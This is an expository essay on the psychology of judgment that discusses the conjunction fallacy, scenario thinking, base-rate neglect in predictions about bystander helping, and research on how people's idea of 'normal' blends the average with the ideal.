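Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested the rule with a short description of a woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. Participants judged the likelihood of several statements about her, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

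Most people thought the second statement more likely than the first. The researchers then tried, in what they called "increasingly desperate" ways, to make the rule obvious:

| Version | Participants | Share breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking eight statements, no training in statistics | 88 | 89% |
| Ranking eight statements, doctoral students in decision science | 32 | 85% |
| Choosing between the two statements alone | 142 | 85% |
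| "Bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Choosing which statement to bet on, for an imaginary $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rating both statements, graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

The sketch of Linda fits a feminist well and a bank teller badly, so adding feminism to the description of her present life makes it more like her. People judging by representativeness would therefore be expected to rate the longer description as more likely. When participants had no sketch and knew only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost all of them obeyed the conjunction rule.

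Even seeing the correct argument didn't help much. Another 58 students read two arguments, one explaining that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller and the other that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. 65% found the second convincing. In later discussions, participants usually accepted the rule, and most didn't try to defend their answers. One said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

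### Forecasts that tell a story

Linda's feminism doesn't explain why she would work in a bank. In other problems the added detail supplies a cause or a motive, and people's judgments depend on whether the story is coherent. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey of men. Most of them (58%) thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was instead Mr. G., another man in the survey, the figure dropped to 29%. Both versions added that a man was over 55, but this helped explain the heart attack only when he was the man who had had it.

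Adding a motive had a similar effect. Students read about a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation, and ranked several things the police might find. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the possibility that he was a drug addict. When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% ranked it higher. The version with the motive cannot be more likely, because it is only one of the ways he could have killed an employee. But readers may not think of a motive by themselves, and without one the killing seems hard to explain.

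Professional forecasters made the same kind of error. In July 1982, 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of various events in the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

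Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is if its cause occurs than to judge how likely both are to occur. A break in relations would be quite likely after an invasion of Poland, and this raises people's estimate for the whole scenario, even though the invasion itself is improbable. They don't think people simply give the first probability in place of the second. In a version of the health survey that asked for percentages, people who broke the rule estimated on average that 45% of the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Other students, asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had one, said 59%. The 45% estimate is too high, but it is lower than 59%, which suggests that the first group wasn't just answering the question put to the second.

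The forecasters' two estimates came from different people, so no individual forecaster contradicted himself. Those who judged the suspension alone may not have thought of Poland. If so, they overlooked one way relations could break down, and 0.14% may have been too low instead of 0.47% being too high. A second question supports this reading. The forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a chance of 0.22%, and the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the smaller difference to the fact that a fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. On either reading, the more detailed scenario received a higher estimate than the simpler one, although it cannot be more likely. Organizations that pay for forecasts often get only one version, so they have no second estimate to compare it with.

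The error is easier to prevent in some problems than in others. When the health survey question used percentages, 65% of students broke the rule. The share fell to 25% when the wording was "how many of the 100 participants", and to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. Kahneman and Tversky later accused Gigerenzer of ignoring this discovery about frequencies, which fits the nested-sets explanation of why counts help.

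### What "and" and "probable" mean

Critics have argued that participants understood the questions differently from the researchers. In ordinary conversation, "Linda is a bank teller" could suggest that she isn't a feminist when it is said next to "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist". "Probable" can mean plausible or believable. "And" can refer to people who belong to either group, as in a letter to "parents and teachers". Hertwig and Gigerenzer, in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, found that people infer nonmathematical meanings of "probability", and concluded that intelligent inferences about language can look like errors of reasoning. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) developed the argument about "and" in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*. Tentori and Crupi (2011) rejected it in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*.

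Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated some of this. They agreed that a feminist bank teller would be a better answer to the question "What do you think Linda is up to these days?", because a useful answer has to be informative as well as probable. But several of their experiments are hard to explain as misunderstandings. In one, they gave 103 doctors lists of symptoms that a patient with a particular illness might have. The doctors ranked an unlikely symptom as less probable than the same symptom combined with a typical one 91% of the time. Of the 62 doctors asked how they had understood the single symptom, 60 said they had assumed the patient could have others as well.

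Another experiment avoided both disputed words. Students chose a sequence of colors to bet on, and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the beginning. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does, but it contains more green and so looks more like what the die would produce. Of 125 students playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence. Many of them probably didn't notice that it contained the shorter one, since 76% of another group accepted the correct argument when they saw it. Their choice was still a mistake about probability, and it can't be explained by how they interpreted "and".

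It remained reasonable to suspect that answers to the Linda problem depended on how people read "and". Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, who disagreed about this, designed experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. For *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), they asked participants how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description. Some participants read "bank tellers and feminists" and others "bank tellers and *are* feminists", which is harder to read as including people who are only one of the two. In one of the three experiments, the second wording lowered the average estimate for Linda from 30 to 22, almost the same as for bank tellers alone, as Hertwig had predicted. In the other two, the conjunction effect persisted.

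Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test in a preregistered experiment with 1,032 people recruited online. They used the two profiles from the earlier study, Linda and James. James is the son of a musician and a painter, and he dropped out of college and traveled to Asia to learn crafts. Each participant judged one description of each person. The average estimates per 100 people were:

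| | Linda | James |
|---|---|---|
| The likely description (feminists; artists) | 58.4 | 36.2 |
| The unlikely description (bank tellers; Republicans) | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 19.6 | 15.6 |

For Linda, the average estimate for the combined description, bank teller and feminist, was 18.8. This was about twice the estimate for bank tellers alone, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Changing "and" to "and are" made no difference. If everyone had read "and" as "either", the average should have been at least 58, because the group would have included all the feminists. If only about one in five people had read it that way, the average could have been 18.8, but then the clearer wording should have lowered it.

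There was no conjunction effect for James. The averages for the combined descriptions were slightly lower than for Republicans alone, as the rule requires. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that James seemed less typical of an artist than Linda did of a feminist, and that being a Republican seemed more likely for James than being a bank teller did for Linda. Earlier research had found the error most often when one part of a description is very likely and the other very unlikely. Their explanation is sensible, but they checked it after seeing the result. Each person also judged only one description, so we can't tell how many people would have broken the rule if they had compared the descriptions directly.

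Language may account for some of the wrong answers about Linda but not for the whole effect. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had designed their problems to produce the error, and the result for James shows that a profile and an unlikely detail don't always produce it.

### When a script is a good guide

Scripts predict best in situations that a person has been through many times. Schank thought that people form a script when the same sequence happens often enough, so a script learned this way contains some information about frequency. It is most reliable for the few steps that are essential to the activity. A customer who has just ordered will very probably eat and pay, and will almost certainly not eat before the food arrives.

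The same script is a poor guide to whether the whole sequence will happen exactly as expected. If each of the 25 actions on the students' restaurant list happened in 95% of meals, independently of the others, all 25 would happen in only about 28% of meals (0.95²⁵). Real actions aren't independent, since eating dessert requires getting it first, but a perfectly typical meal is still less common than any of its parts. Similarly, a plan with five steps, each with an 80% chance of success if the earlier ones succeed, will work about 33% of the time. Each step looks likely, while the ways to fail are individually unlikely and don't form a story. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios therefore biases people toward expecting a plan to succeed.

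They add that a lawyer who guesses at a missing motive may make a case more convincing, although the guess can only lower the probability that the whole account is true. Scenarios are still useful, as long as people don't treat a story's vividness as a measure of its probability. A scenario can show that something is possible, or bring to mind a danger that nobody had considered. A story about how someone else might have killed the victim can give a jury good reason to doubt the defendant's guilt, even if the story itself isn't probable.

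In unfamiliar situations, people may have no script to use. Schank gives the example of a man who wants to become chief supervisor at a plant and decides to get some arsenic. Readers understand him at once because they can work out his plan from his goal and from what arsenic does, without knowing the usual steps for becoming a supervisor. Similarly, Schank and Abelson say in *Plans* that someone who is often stopped for speeding might have a script for it, but others have to rely on more general knowledge of goals and how people reach them.

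People can also apply the wrong script. Bower and colleagues describe a story that seems to be about a restaurant meal but turns out to be about a political fundraiser, where many of the reader's expectations no longer apply. Some people encourage this mistake on purpose. A quarterback who pretends to run with the ball wants the defenders to expect a run, and a swindler depends on the victim's idea of how an honest deal goes.

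People learn some scripts secondhand, a possibility Bower and colleagues allow for. Someone who has never been in a courtroom may have a detailed script for a trial from films, but no experience of how often any part of it happens. People may also learn parts of a script by being told how to behave. A visitor may learn that customers ought to leave a tip, for example, but not how many of them do.

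## Predicting who helps a stranger in distress

Most people know that someone who hears a stranger in danger ought to help, but few have seen enough emergencies to know how often bystanders do. In *Attribution and the Psychology of Prediction* (1975), Richard Nisbett and Eugene Borgida told students how often people had helped in an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, then checked whether this changed the students' predictions about particular people. In that experiment, most people who thought they were part of a large group helped late or never.

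### A seizure over the intercom

Darley and Latané took their question from the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. The New York Times had reported that 38 people saw the attack and none called the police, an account it much later admitted was grossly exaggerated. Many commentators blamed apathy. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) suggested instead that each witness feels less responsible when others could also help.

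To test this, they put students at New York University in separate rooms to talk over an intercom about the problems of college life. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter had promised not to listen. Every voice except the student's own was a recording. The first speaker mentioned he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he became loud and incoherent, begged for help, choked and said he was going to die. His microphone cut out after 125 seconds. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and stopped the experiment after six minutes.

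| Other bystanders the student believed were listening | Students | Went for help before the microphone cut out | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who thought no one else was listening eventually left the room. Of the 13 who thought four others were listening, 4 left before the microphone cut out, 4 left later and 5 never left.

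The students who stayed put did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. They did not have a distinctive personality either. Of 16 personality and background measures, only the size of the community where a student grew up correlated significantly with speed of helping (r = −0.26), and one such result among 16 could easily be chance.

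### Predicting what two people did

Nisbett and Borgida described the procedure to students at the University of Michigan. They also told some of them that most participants had never helped or had helped only after a long delay. Margin Notes, a set of reading notes on Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, puts the share of participants who helped at 27%. This figure probably counts only quick help, since it is close to the 31% in the bottom row of the table. The students then watched short interviews with two supposed participants, who came across as pleasant and ordinary, and predicted what each had done.

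Social psychologists use the term "consensus information" for a base rate of this kind, which shows whether most people respond to a situation in the same way. It is central to attribution theory, which Harold Kelley set out in 1967. *Popular induction* (Nisbett, Borgida and colleagues, 1982) describes attribution theory as the most influential cognitive theory among social psychologists at the time. In Kelley's theory, people look for causes somewhat as scientists do. If nearly everyone stays in the room, the situation probably explains why any one person stayed, and there is little reason to think that person callous.

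Students made the same predictions whether or not they knew how few people had helped quickly, according to Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*. When judging why a particular participant had never helped, students blamed his personality just as often if they knew that most of the others had been equally unhelpful.

Under Bayes' rule, the two groups' predictions should have been far apart. Suppose students who hadn't heard the result assumed 80% of people would help quickly, which is odds of 4 to 1. The informed students should have started from 27%, which is odds of 27 to 73. Both groups saw the same interviews, so the likelihood ratio cancels, as it did for the engineers and lawyers, and the uninformed students' odds should have been about 11 times the informed students' odds (4 ÷ (27/73) ≈ 10.8).

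The informed students would have had good reason to predict quick help only if the interview was strong evidence. A person who helped quickly would have to be at least 2.7 times as likely as one who didn't to come across as these two did. It is hard to believe that a short, friendly conversation could be such strong evidence when Darley and Latané's personality tests had predicted almost nothing.

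Big Think reports that this experiment made Kahneman wonder whether teaching psychology was a waste of time. Students could learn a surprising fact about human behavior without changing what they expected of the next person they met.

### From two people to everyone

Another group of students learned the procedure but not the overall result. They watched the same interviews and learned that neither person interviewed had helped. According to Kahneman, their estimates of how the participants as a whole had behaved were close to the true figure. Nisbett and Borgida wrote that people's unwillingness to reason from the general to the particular was "matched only by their willingness to infer the general from the particular".

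How much two cases should change an estimate depends on what a person expected beforehand and how firmly. Someone who thinks every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely should estimate, after seeing two people fail to help, that 25% of people help. This follows from Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the cases seen, giving 1 out of 4. The estimate is close to the actual rate, but students who hadn't heard the result seem to have expected most people to help. Someone as sure of this as if they had already watched 8 out of 10 people help should lower their estimate only from 80% to 67%, or 8 out of 12.

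The experimenters chose what to show, so the two people were not the random pair that both calculations assume. If the students had learned that both people rushed to help, they would presumably have made an equally confident estimate in the wrong direction. The question may also have given them a hint, because a researcher who mentions that two pleasant people did nothing, and then asks about the rest, seems to have a surprising result in mind. Their accuracy is therefore not good evidence that they reasoned well. The change in their expectations is more informative, because the full statistics had not changed the other group's predictions in this way.

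### An ideal of decency or a mistaken estimate

Of the experiments on base rates, this is the clearest test of whether a prescriptive template can take the place of a statistical norm. The researchers had told the students the base rate, and the interviews gave them almost nothing else to go on. The students could still draw on the idea that a decent person helps, and predictions based on that idea would match the ones they made. Knowing that most people failed to help doesn't change what they ought to have done, so the statistic has no obvious place in a forecast that starts from what people ought to do.

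A template would also explain why two cases had more effect than the statistic. A student who learns that most participants failed to help can suppose that most of them were not very decent, and still expect the pleasant person in the film to help. That expectation is harder to keep after learning that two pleasant people did nothing, because their cases show that people who seem decent may not help.

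But neglecting the base rate isn't itself evidence of a template, since people also neglect base rates when they guess whether someone is an engineer, which nobody has a duty to be. The case for a template depends on the fact that the students expected too much helping, and they may have done so because they were wrong about the facts. In most emergencies that people see or hear about, somebody does help. Darley and Latané give the chance that at least one of n bystanders helps as 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is each bystander's probability of helping. With five bystanders who each have a 31% chance of acting before the microphone cuts out, the victim has an 84% chance of getting help (1 − 0.69⁵), almost the same as with a lone bystander, who is more likely to act. A person who has seen many victims get help could easily conclude that most bystanders are helpful, without considering what bystanders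 ought to do.

Resemblance is another possible explanation, because a pleasant person seems more like someone who helps than someone who ignores a seizure. People's idea of normal behavior may also already combine what is common with what is proper, in which case they have no separate ideal to substitute. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the experiment with an equally surprising base rate for something nobody is obliged to do. If people used that base rate but still ignored the one about helping, the case for a template would be much stronger.

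### Doubts about the sample

Gary Wells and John Harvey offered a different explanation in 1977. Students who read that hardly anyone helped may have decided that the participants were unusual, and so had no reason to apply the figure to other people or to change their minds about what caused the behavior. When Wells and Harvey stressed that the sample was random, people did use the base rate. Borgida contested Wells and Harvey's conclusions in 1978.

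The objection has some force. A student in Michigan could well have thought that a few New Yorkers in a strange experiment were unlike most people. Gigerenzer and colleagues later found a similar effect in the problem about engineers and lawyers, where students gave the base rate more weight after watching a random draw. But the two people in the interviews supposedly came from the group that the statistic described, so its base rate should have applied to them even if the group was odd. Students who distrusted the statistic because of its sample should also have refused to generalize from two people.

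Twenty years later, Wells defended people's explanations of behavior on other grounds. Windschitl and Wells (1997), in *Behavioral Consensus Information Affects People's Inferences about Population Traits*, point out that Bayes' rule doesn't require people to think better of someone when they learn that most others behaved the same way. Suppose a student believes that 20 of every 100 people would fail to help, and that 10 of those 20 are callous. A person who failed to help then has a 50% chance of being callous. If the student learns that the real number is 70, and now believes that 35 of those 70 are callous, the chance is still 50%, but the student's opinion of people in general has changed.

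In Windschitl and Wells's experiment, which used two scenarios and 84 participants, consensus information had no effect on what people concluded about the individual's traits, but it had a robust effect on the traits they attributed to the average person. Windschitl and Wells therefore deny that people neglect such information, although they doubt that anyone uses it by working through Bayes' rule. If people respond to the seizure experiment in the same way, they will think less of people in general but no better of the individual who stayed in the room, which fits the idea of a template quite well.

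The argument doesn't justify the predictions, because if 27 of 100 participants helped quickly, a participant picked at random has a 27% chance of having done so, whatever the other 73 were like.

Later studies also found that people resist this kind of information, though it has some effect on them. In *Swimming upstream against the fundamental attribution error*, Pietromonaco and Nisbett (1982) had people read about another helping experiment, in which being in a hurry strongly affected whether people helped and several personality traits did not. Readers generalized only weakly from this result. In *Does group discussion facilitate the use of consensus information*, Wright, Christie and Luus (1990) gave participants seven minutes to discuss a case in a group, think about it alone or look through other people's answers. Consensus information affected only those who had the discussion, so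 time to think was evidently not enough to make people use it.

### When people do reason statistically

In 1983 Nisbett and three colleagues asked when people do use statistics without prompting. They proposed that people are more likely to do so when they can see the possible outcomes and how the cases arise, when they recognize that chance plays a part, and when their culture treats statistical reasoning as the proper approach to such events. A roll of a die meets all three conditions. Helpfulness was one of their examples of something that doesn't, because it is hard to list the degrees of help a person might give, or to say what it would mean to run the same emergency again.

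One of their experiments tested how far people generalize from a few cases. They told 46 students to imagine exploring an island and finding, say, a rare element that conducts electricity or a tribesman who is obese. From a single sample of the element, the most common estimate was that 100% of it would conduct. Students were more cautious about the tribe, even when they imagined meeting 20 obese men, and their estimates rose with the number of men. So people understand that a varied group calls for a larger sample. The students who generalized from two unhelpful people seem to have assumed that helpfulness varies little between people, more like conductivity within an element than obesity within a tribe.

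Another experiment made the role of chance obvious. It asked 157 students to advise David, a student choosing between two colleges. His friends at the first are happy and his friends at the second have many complaints, but he prefers the second after visiting each for a day. Among students who read this version, 74% favored the second college. In the other version, David picks what to see on each campus by dropping a pencil onto a list, and only 56% favored the second college. The share who mentioned the quality of his evidence, such as how little a day can show, rose from 35% to 56%. Although random selection makes David's impressions more trustworthy, fewer students followed them, apparently because the pencil reminded them that a day's visit is only a sample.

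Experience in a field has a similar effect. The same students considered why football players who are brilliant at tryouts usually turn out to be only somewhat better than the rest. The statistical explanation is that a player who does brilliantly at a tryout is often having an unusually good day. Of the students who had played team sports, 56% chose this explanation, compared with 35% of the others. In a version about actors at auditions, 59% of students with acting experience chose it, compared with 29% of those without. The difference for football was not statistically significant on its own (p = .10), but the two differences combined were (p = .001). The students weren't assigned their experience at random, and some may have recognized a standard answer from their sport.

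Training in statistics also helps with everyday questions. In one study, people explained why someone who had a wonderful first meal at a restaurant was disappointed on returning. College students without statistical training almost never suggested that the first meal might have been good by luck. When the diner had chosen that meal by dropping a pencil on a menu in Japanese, about half did. More than 80% of scientists with doctorates gave a statistical answer to both versions. Scientists may have reasoned better even before their training, but a telephone survey about sports avoided most of that problem by comparing students at the start and end of the same introductory statistics course. The course significantly improved answers to three of the five questions.

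Even a short lesson on sampling, with gumballs drawn from a jar and a few worked examples, improved people's answers. Examples from one kind of problem helped as much with other kinds, including problems about personal judgments, where people seldom think of statistics. Nisbett and colleagues concede that some statisticians might not think a statistical answer suits every such problem. A statistical answer is easier to justify when predicting whether a person picked from a known group helped quickly, because the share of the group that did so gives the starting odds.

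## The normal amount of television

The students who expected strangers to help may have relied on an idea of normal behavior that combines what people do with what they should do. Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, two researchers at Yale, think that people's idea of the normal usually combines the two. In *Normality* (2017), they tested this with everyday quantities, such as hours of television.

A mixed idea like this would mislead people less than a prescriptive template, because it takes account of what people actually do and only shifts the answer toward the ideal.

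### Average, ideal and normal amounts

In the first study, 92 people recruited online answered questions about 20 quantities. About a third of them guessed the average amount of each, another third gave the ideal amount, and the rest said what a normal amount would be. These are some of the mean answers:

| | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
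| Hours of exercise a week | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Servings of vegetables a month | 34.8 | 67.7 | 52.0 |
| Lies told a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Share of middle school students bullied | 27.6% | 2.3% | 27.3% |
| Books read a year | 10.1 | 26.2 | 9.9 |
| Minutes a doctor runs late | 17.8 | 4.0 | 18.5 |

By these figures, a person who watches four hours of television a day watches an average amount but more than a normal amount. For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal. Books and late doctors were among the six exceptions.

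Bear and Knobe used regression to estimate how strongly the average and the ideal each predicted the normal amount. A regression finds the weights with which several factors together best predict an outcome. Because the quantities ranged from about five computer crashes a month to more than 2,000 calories a day, they first converted the mean answers to logarithms. The weight was 0.70 for the average and 0.33 for the ideal. If two quantities had the same average but the ideal for one was a standard deviation higher, its predicted normal amount would be a third of a standard deviation higher.

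The average alone explained 93% of the variation in the normal amounts, and the average and the ideal together explained 96%. The ideal thus explained about half of the variation that the average left unexplained. That remainder was small because almost any sensible guess will predict that people consume more calories than their computers have crashes.

For television, the normal amount lies 58% of the way from the average to the ideal. *Folk Judgments of Normality* (Bear and Knobe, 2015), an earlier report of the same data, treated the normal amount as a mixture of the average and the ideal and estimated the ideal's share at 18% to 39%. Television therefore shows a larger shift toward the ideal than most of the examples.

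### Other explanations of the first study

Bear and Knobe picked quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, because otherwise they couldn't tell which one people were using. The 70% figure therefore doesn't show how often people's idea of the normal departs from the average in ordinary life.

The averages are also guesses that nobody checked against real figures, which doesn't weaken a claim about what people believe. But the guesses came from different people than the normal amounts did, and only about 30 people guessed each average, so they are a rough measure of what the people in the "normal" group thought the average was. When a regression includes a rough measure of one factor, some of that factor's influence can show up in the weight of another factor that correlates with it. The published weights imply that the averages and the ideals had a correlation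 of about 0.8, so the ideal's true influence could be smaller than 0.33.

Counting how many normal amounts fall between the average and the ideal avoids this problem, but the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Bear and Knobe compared their 70% (14 of 20) with the third they would expect if the three numbers fell in random order. But if people who were asked for a normal amount tried to state the average and missed slightly in either direction, about half of the normal amounts would fall between the average and the ideal, and 14 out of 20 is not significantly more than half (p = .115). A better test is whether the normal amounts tend to lie on the ideal's side of the average. They did for 15 of the 20 quantities, which is just significant (p = .041).

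People may also have understood "average" and "normal" as different statistics. A few compulsive liars would raise the mean number of lies far above the number a typical person tells. Anyone who took "normal" to mean "typical" would give a number below the average without thinking about how much people ought to lie. Since the ideal was below the average for 16 of the 20 quantities, such answers would look like a shift toward the ideal.

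This can't explain the answers about exercise and vegetables, where the ideal was higher than the average and the normal amount was higher too. For reading books and cleaning the house, the ideal was also higher than the average, but the normal amount was slightly below it. Bear and Knobe acknowledge that people may be using the median, the mode or some other statistic. When they repeated the study with more people, three of the six exceptions recurred, so they doubt that the normal is just a weighted combination of the average and the ideal.

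### Large amounts and good examples

If people have a single mixed idea of the normal, it should affect more than their use of the word "normal". To call an amount large, for instance, people have to compare it with a standard. Bear and Knobe describe an experiment by Paul Egré and Florian Cova in which half the children in a fire died and half survived. People agreed more readily that "many children died" than that "many children survived". Perhaps they set a lower standard for deaths because deaths are bad, but a purely statistical standard could produce the same result, since children's deaths are also rare.

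In their second study, Bear and Knobe asked 101 people to rate how large or small various amounts were. From these ratings, they estimated the point at which an amount went from small to large. For television this was 3.83 hours a day, ten minutes below the average of four hours. Across the 20 quantities, the average had a weight of 0.97 and the ideal had a weight of 0.04, although the ideal's effect was still statistically significant (p = .029).

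The 2015 report gave the ideal a weight of 0.23 on the same kind of question and put the change from small to large at 3.15 hours of television. Half of the amounts people rated in that version lay between the average and the ideal, while the amounts in the later version were centered on the average. People may tend to call amounts near the middle of whatever range they see neither large nor small, which would overstate the ideal's influence in the earlier version and understate it in the later one. Either way, these ratings are weak support for a mixed standard.

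The third study was about prototypes, the examples that best represent a category. Bear and Knobe wrote six descriptions for each of eight categories, such as grandmothers, salads and hospitals. They asked 542 people to rate how average each one was, how ideal it was, or how good, paradigmatic or prototypical an example it was, and averaged the last three ratings into one score. Averageness alone explained 50% of the variation in this score, and adding idealness raised this to 87%. For example, people rated a grandmother who bakes, reads and is sometimes grumpy as the most average, but a sweet one who tells stories and knits as more representative of grandmothers.

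The trouble is that a "good example" of a hospital could simply be a good hospital. Bear and Knobe published the ratings of all 48 descriptions, so it is possible to look at the questions separately. These are the averages over the eight categories, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Description | Average? | Ideal? | Good example? | Prototypical example? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with some flaws | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
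| Superb | 3.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Terrible | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Odd but fairly good | 2.2 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.1 |

People rated the superb cases as better examples than the ordinary ones, but as less prototypical. Much of the effect of ideals on the combined score therefore comes from the word "good". But ideals also affected the prototypicality ratings. People rated the odd cases as more prototypical than the terrible ones, which were slightly closer to average but much further from ideal.

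### An invented hunting tool

In these three studies, Bear and Knobe measured what people already believed, so an unmeasured factor could explain the results. For the fourth, they made up a hunting tool called a stagnar and controlled everything people learned about it.

Each of 302 people saw pictures of 100 stagnars for one second each, with a grade from A to F for how well each stagnar worked. Some people saw mostly short stagnars and others mostly long ones. The computer also picked an ideal length at random for each person and gave the highest grades to stagnars close to that length. Afterward, people adjusted a slider until the stagnar on the screen looked normal or, in a control group, average.

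People's answers about the normal length depended on both the average, with a weight of 0.23, and the ideal, with a weight of 0.32. In the control group, the average had a weight of 0.50 and the ideal −0.17, so those people's answers moved slightly away from the ideal. This rules out the explanation that people remembered the well-graded stagnars better and so thought they were more common. Because each person's ideal length was set at random, the experiment supports the claim that changing what is ideal changes what people call normal.

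If people used a prescriptive template, or ideal, to judge what is common, the control group's estimates of the average should have moved toward that ideal. They did not, but the group had just seen 100 examples, and nobody has moral feelings about the length of a stagnar. People might still rely on an ideal when they have seen few cases, as with emergencies.

A stagnar has a purpose, and "normal" can mean working as it should, so some people may have set the slider to the length that worked best for hunting. The average and the ideal together explained only 15% of the variation in the answers, so different people may have approached the question differently. Another 389 people rated stagnars as large or small, and the ideal had a weight of 0.21 in their ratings. Bear and Knobe disclosed that they looked at the data after 150 people, found no significant effect of the ideal, and then recruited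 more. This makes the result less convincing than the one for "normal", although the effect was clear in the full sample.

### One mixed idea or two meanings

An average that falls between two numbers may describe hardly anyone, as the clusters of answers to the taxicab problem show. If 58% of people had taken "a normal amount of television" to mean the ideal and 42% had taken it to mean the average, the mean answer would also have been about three hours, even though no individual would have combined the two ideas.

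The philosopher Tomasz Wysocki ran four experiments on this question. *Normality: a Two-Faced Concept* (Wysocki 2020) reports first that people's judgments of how normal something is varied with how common and how good they thought it was, and then that changing either one changed the judgments. One scenario, which Bear and Knobe describe, involved a college student with strong political opinions. People found the opinions more normal if they thought them common, and also if they approved of them. An earlier study in Polish by Wysocki and Szubert, whose title translates roughly as "Are exceptionally fragile bones less normal than an exceptionally helpful neighbor?", also found that whether people call something normal depends both on how common it is and on whether they judge it good or bad.

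These results could still be explained by some people going by frequency and others by goodness. Wysocki's fourth experiment counts against this, because frequency and goodness both affected the same person's judgments. But people who were more sensitive to one were less sensitive to the other.

Frequency and goodness both mattered only when people judged a scenario by itself. When they saw contrasting scenarios one after another, only frequency counted. Perhaps the contrast makes people notice that whether something is common and whether it is good are separate questions, and they then decide that "normal" is about the first. This is encouraging because it suggests that people can keep the two apart fairly easily once something prompts them to. Bear and Knobe are less optimistic in their newspaper essay *Caught in the normalisation trap*, where they write that separating the typical from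 the acceptable "takes some discipline".

Philosophers disagree about whether this means "normal" has separate statistical and normative senses. Jon Bebb argued in 2023 that there is no reason to think it does. Keller (2025) replied in *A new 'normal'* that it does, and suggested that this is because regularities and rules are closely connected. On Keller's view, a person who calls three hours of television normal might mean it in either sense, whereas Bear and Knobe treat normality as a single idea with a statistical part and a normative part. Wysocki's trade-off fits both views, since someone could lean toward one sense or give more weight to one part. The disagreement matters little in practice to a listener, who can't tell from the word "normal" alone how much of the speaker's judgment is about frequency.

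Researchers have since applied the theory to other concepts. According to a notice by Bauer (2026) in *Talk*, Knobe was to lecture in January 2026 on how people's ideas of normality affect what they regard as innate, as a cause or as a disease. The evidence about disease is mixed. *The Folk Concept of Disease* (2023) tentatively concluded that value judgments don't seem to influence what people call a disease, but *Normality and the Ordinary Concept of Disease* describes two preregistered experiments that support Knobe's view. In one, whether people called a condition a disease depended on how common it was and how bad it was, but the effect of frequency vanished once the researchers took into account people's judgments of how normal the condition was.

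In the other experiment, people who read that a condition was or wasn't normal changed their judgments much more than people who read how common it was. This fits a mixed idea of normality, but a simpler explanation is that "normal" can mean healthy, so telling people a condition isn't normal may come close to telling them it is a disease.

### Abnormal without being improbable

Bear and Knobe assume that people compare things with an idea of the normal. The older *Norm Theory* (Kahneman and Miller, 1986) doesn't require people to have that idea in advance. It proposes that an event brings its own alternatives to mind and that people judge the event against them. An event seems abnormal if different outcomes come to mind easily, and normal if it mainly brings to mind events like itself.

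In one example, Marty is emotional and loved his aunt. A person who knows this may be surprised if he doesn't cry at her funeral, even if he rarely cries and nobody else there is crying, because it is easy to imagine him in tears.

In an experiment by Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland, people recommended compensation for a man who had been severely injured in a robbery. In one version of the story, he was in the store where he usually shopped. In the other, he had gone to a different store because his regular one was closed for renovations. People recommended over $100,000 more in the second version, although they judged the chance of being shot to be equally low in both stores.

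In that version the man's choice of store was unusual, so frequency may still have played a part. Another experiment avoids this problem. A man survived a plane crash in a remote area but died of exposure on the way to safety, either 75 miles or a quarter of a mile short of it. People recommended more compensation for his family when he died a quarter of a mile short. Neither distance is more routine, but it is much easier to imagine someone walking another quarter of a mile than another 75 miles.

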